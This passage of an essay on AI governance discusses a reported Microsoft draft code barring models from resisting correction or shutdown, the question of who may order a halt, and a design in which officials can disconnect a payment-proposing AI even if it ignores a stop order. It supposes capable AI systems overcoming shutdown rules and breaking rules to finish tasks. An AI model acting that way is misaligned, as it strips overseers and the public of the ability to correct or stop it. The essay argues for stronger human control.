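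In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code that would require its own models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The company would also treat any breach of the code as a failure, to stop models from breaking rules in order to finish a task. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that secondary systems to which a model delegates work would also have to obey shutdown instructions, which "authorised people" would have the power to give.

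The draft states an intention but gives no evidence that models will comply. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft wasn't yet using it in training and planned to apply a revised version from 2027. A public body would also need to know who counts as authorised under the rule. If only the supplier's staff can stop a system, a court depends on the supplier to carry out an order to halt it, so the contract should also let named public officials stop it.

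Rost explains that a shutdown rule is hardest to guarantee for the most capable systems because they could overcome it. Either training must make such a system willing to accept the limit, or engineers must make the limit unbreakable, and nobody has demonstrated how to do this for a system that capable. Rost leaves open whether a system might reason its way to accepting correction because it understood the value of human trust. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar doubts that the most powerful systems could satisfy even a publicity requirement, and thinks democracies should ask whether they want anyone to build them.

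While that question remains open, a benefits agency can protect itself by letting a capable AI system propose payments and having a separate, simple program make them within limits the legislature has set. The AI system would have no other access to the money or the records, and officials could disconnect it even if it did not obey an instruction to stop.
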